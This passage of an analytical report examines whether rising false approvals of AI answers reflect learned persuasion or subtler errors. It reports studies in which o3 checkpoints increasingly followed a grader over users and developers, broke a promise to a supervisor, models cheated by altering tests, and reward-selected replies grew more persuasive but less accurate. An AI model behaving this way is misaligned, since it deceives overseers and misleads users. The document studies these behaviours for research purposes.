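Giving raters more time or better tools is the weakest of the six tests for identifying the cause, because it should reduce false approvals whether they come from learned persuasion or from capability. Comparing the effects of time and tools is more informative. More time should help raters who recalculate each step find more subtle errors. Those convinced by a persuasive explanation may reread it and agree again, but change their minds when they run the program or look up a quotation.

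The right tool for telling the two apart may depend on the release. If raters only get time to write more simple tests, a model trained to pass such tests will probably pass many of the new ones too, and its errors may appear only with unusual inputs. Wen and colleagues didn't vary their raters' ability or time limits, so it is unclear how much of the effect they found would remain if raters had longer to check.

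Testing a model with new raters can show whether it has adapted to the people whose approval shaped its training. Suppose the false approval rate rises from 40% to 55% with raters like those used in training, but only from 40% to 44% with people from another profession who are equally good at catching known errors. The extra 11-point rise in the first group would suggest that the model exploits that group's habits. If the rate rose by 15 points in both groups, the cause would remain unclear, because different people can share weaknesses. AI raters can too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a small model trained on AI judges' verdicts learned patterns that fooled stronger judges, including GPT-4.1.

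### A rise on easy problems

A higher false approval rate on easy problems suggests learned persuasion, because raters should recognise most errors on those problems however capable the model is. But the rate can also rise when a better model stops making most of its obvious errors and still makes a few unusual ones.

The false approval rate is also uncertain when so few mistakes remain. If raters approve 7 of 20 wrong answers, the rate is 35%, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

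Raters may check answers to easy problems less carefully when they trust the newer release, and a problem that is easy to solve may still be hard to check. The wider gap between approval and correctness is better evidence of persuasion if it also appears on problems that both releases fail and where raters easily caught other models' errors in a separate trial.

### Siding with the grader during one training run

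In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI compared four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested whether the model increasingly did what it believed its grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training.

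When a model's grader and developers prefer the same behavior, a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developers. The team therefore created a conflict by further training copies of each checkpoint on invented news articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of Python code while users preferred the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The styles differed only in matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. If each copy adopted the style it had learned the grader preferred, the model was following the grader over the users. The team also created conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, between the grader and a fictional EU law, and among the users, the leadership and the law.

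On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party the grader was compared with. The model's preferences changed much less in the three comparisons without the grader, although one of them probably grew stronger too.

Greater capability could have contributed to this result. A later checkpoint that remembers the invented documents better might act more strongly on an existing preference for the grader. Later checkpoints did mention the documents more often in their reasoning. The rise remained when the team counted only responses that recalled the documents correctly, but on each of the ten tests added to the original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

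The change was also large in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
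| Grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference (points) | 16 | 78 |

The study resembles the comparison of checkpoints while correctness is flat, but it held the task and the method constant, not the model's capability. It also followed only one training run and did not include a copy of the model trained with a different reward.

Two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, can be compared before and after Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by changing the tests. On one choice of coding style, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points before this training and 86 after. Kimi K2.5's was 2 points before and 15 after.

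These results don't measure the approval–correctness gap, because raters didn't judge whether answers were right and a choice of quotation marks has no right answer. Siding with a reliable grader could make a model's answers more correct. A model can also learn convincing habits because they were rewarded, without learning anything about a grader. Such a model could have a high false approval rate but show little tendency to side with the grader in this test.

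### Scale and post-training in political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) separated the effect of a model's scale from that of post-training, which follows its initial training on large amounts of text. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues, most with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The persuasive effect was the difference in final agreement between people a model had tried to persuade and a control group.

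To isolate the effect of scale, the team gave open models of different sizes the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training raised the persuasive effect by 1.83 points. The team also compared two versions of GPT-4o, which it treated as equal in scale. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower.

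Post-training can make a model more capable as well as more persuasive, so this comparison doesn't separate capability from rewards for approval. Another part of the study separates them better. The team trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. For two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by an average of 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Because the reward model only selected replies, the gain can't have come from making the model that wrote them more capable.

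False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to use fabricated information made its claims less accurate but did not make it significantly more persuasive. The number of factual claims seems to have mattered more, since each additional claim was associated with a rise in persuasion of about 0.3 points. If raters respond to answers similarly, a model could gain approval by giving them more claims than they have time to check.

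The study doesn't measure the gap between approval and correctness either. Political opinions have no answer key, and participants reported their own views instead of judging whether an answer was correct. The models were also explicitly told to persuade. The results are good evidence that selecting for persuasion can work without a more capable model, but they don't show how much ordinary approval training increases false approvals.

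### What outsiders can establish

People outside the developer can use an anchor set to establish that false approvals have risen, and they can run the four tests that need only finished answers. These tests can show, for example, that most of the rise disappears when the answers have the same style. They can't show that a reward for approval produced the style, because the developer may also have changed the example answers, the instructions or the other rewards.

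The four tests are less informative without details of the training. An outsider who doesn't know which raters a developer used can't be sure that new raters are unlike them. Missing details also limit comparisons across many commercial models. Among models that companies had post-trained themselves, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in scale added 0.32 points to the persuasive effect, with an uncertainty range of −1.18 to 1.85. Each company had used its own undisclosed methods, so differences in post-training could hide or imitate an effect of scale.

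Outsiders can compare training stages when developers publish the intermediate models, as with Tulu and OLMo. Otherwise they need the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research could study o3's checkpoints because OpenAI took part and did most of the training for the experiments. A developer could also train two copies of a model, one on approval and the other on correctness, and publish each copy's correctness rate and false approval rate without releasing either model.

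### Whether the cause matters

One view is that the cause of false approvals matters little to users, because a wrong answer misleads them whether its errors are subtle or the model has learned to persuade. A clear warning or an independent check would protect them in both cases. A developer that finds a rise in false approvals has good reason to act before it knows the cause.

For developers, the stronger argument is the opposing one, that the cause determines the remedy. If the errors are only subtler, raters need more time, better tools or more expertise, and removing the approval reward would do little. If approval training is responsible, better tools will catch some of the errors, but further training will favour those that raters still miss. The developer then has to change what training rewards, for instance by using verified answers where they exist or by giving the reward model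 the source text it needs to check a quotation.

Further training may not be enough if the model has learned to pursue its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model can earn the same reward as one that does what its developers intend, so training has nothing to correct. Punishing the bad behaviour that graders catch may only teach the model what they check. A developer can warn users without knowing why false approvals have risen, but it needs to know why before it trains the next release on the same reward.
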